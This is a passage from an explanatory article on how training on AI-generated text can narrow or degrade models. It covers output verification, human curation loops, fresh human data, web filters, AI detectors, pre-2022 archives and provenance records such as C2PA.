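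Both projects ran for only one round and started from existing text, so they show that synthetic text can be useful, but not what would happen after ten generations. Pleias also relied on a stronger model for examples of good reasoning, so some of its success comes from what that model had learned, including from people.

Checking the output before training on it can reduce the risk. *It's All Training* cites work by Feng and colleagues (2024) on avoiding collapse through this kind of verification. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 69 of every 100 answers, and 6 of those are wrong, so the error rate falls to about 9%. This works only if the checker accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The checker's mistakes also remain, and over many rounds a model can converge on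 them, as the earlier work on linear regression showed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly associates collapse mainly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and recommends mixing in human data, using several models, and removing duplicates.

### When people choose what gets published

People rarely publish everything a model gives them. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users choose which to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from people's preferences even though nobody collected ratings. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when this process repeats.

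Suppose a chatbot gives funny and serious replies equally often. People see random pairs of replies and publish one from each. When a pair contains one of each kind, they choose the funny reply three times in four. If the chatbot's share of funny replies is p, the share among published replies is:

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.75

The first term covers pairs in which both replies are funny, and the second covers mixed pairs. Starting from 50%, the share of funny replies rises to 62.5%. If the next chatbot learns that share exactly and people choose again, the share rises to 74%, and another round raises it to 84%. After ten rounds it is 99.8%, and serious replies have almost vanished, although people would still choose them in a quarter of mixed pairs.

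Without selection, random errors would push the share up in some runs and down in others. Human choice gives the process a direction and keeps out much of the nonsense that random decay produces, but it still removes variety. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the output converges on whatever the people choosing prefer most. When users have very many options, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as training on human feedback with a drift penalty of β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round.

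The proof assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly and that everyone chooses by the same standard. On the real web, different communities like different things, which should preserve more variety.

Fresh human text can also limit the loss. If people write funny and serious replies equally often, and a share f of each round's data is fresh, then:

new share = f × 50% + (1 − f) × share among published replies

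If half the data is fresh, funny replies settle at about 62%. If only a tenth is fresh, they settle at about 90%, so some serious replies remain but most of the original balance is lost. Fresh text also helps less if the people writing it have started to imitate the chatbot.

Hostile selection is harder to correct. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated people choosing outputs to mislead the next model. Adding real images brought the model closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount didn't undo the damage.

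Measurements of the web show some of the expected narrowing. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Chatbots' usual habits could explain both findings, even if no model had trained on earlier models' output. The team didn't find a significant increase in factual errors or a significant loss of distinct writing styles, although most Americans in its survey expected both.

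### Filters, archives and records of origin

Existing quality filters don't reliably remove bad machine-made text. Some site owners run Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of automatically generated nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one such page in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus. The page contains phrases like "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for being English. When the researchers reproduced the filtering, 3% of the maze pages got through. Fluent model output should be even harder for such filters to catch, since it looks like good writing.

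AI detectors work better in English than in other languages. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured, filtering with Open Pangram would reduce the share of English pages with AI text from 33% to about 12%, but would also remove about 4% of the human pages. In other languages, it would reduce the share only from 17% to about 12%, even if it flagged no human pages by mistake.

Filtering also changes whose writing remains. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. They estimated 28% for the UK and 85% for South Korea. A developer who removed every paper polished by a model would lose much of Korean science, including work whose findings were produced without one.

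*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing power, training on raw web text would produce a better model than training on filtered text. For some filters, this would take around 10³⁰ operations, about 20 times the largest training run that Villalobos and colleagues expected for 2028. The paper's experiments used pages collected before 2023, which probably contained little AI text, so they don't show that larger models can be trained well on a web full of it.

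Archives from before 2022 avoid most of the problem. Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 pages from 2019–2021, and it flagged only two. A crawler's timestamp is better evidence of a page's age than the date printed on it, because it shows that the page existed by then. Common Crawl has published its archives since 2008, so smaller developers can use them too. Keeping this text in every new training set would meet one of the conditions for Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result.

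But an archive can't grow, and it gets out of date. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would lack information about later laws, discoveries and programming tools. Developers could use old text to preserve variety and add newer text, from sources they have reason to trust, to keep up with events. Shumailov and colleagues also expect data from people's genuine interactions with AI systems to become more valuable.

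Records of origin could make newer text easier to trust. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that detectors and watermarks (hidden patterns that mark text as a model's) will be enough, because detection may become less reliable and people can easily get around watermarks. They suggest standards like C2PA, which attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how people have changed it. For their own synthetic data, developers can simply label it when they generate it. For public text, a signature can prove only that a newspaper published an article on a certain day and that nobody has altered it since, so the reporter may still have used a chatbot to write it.
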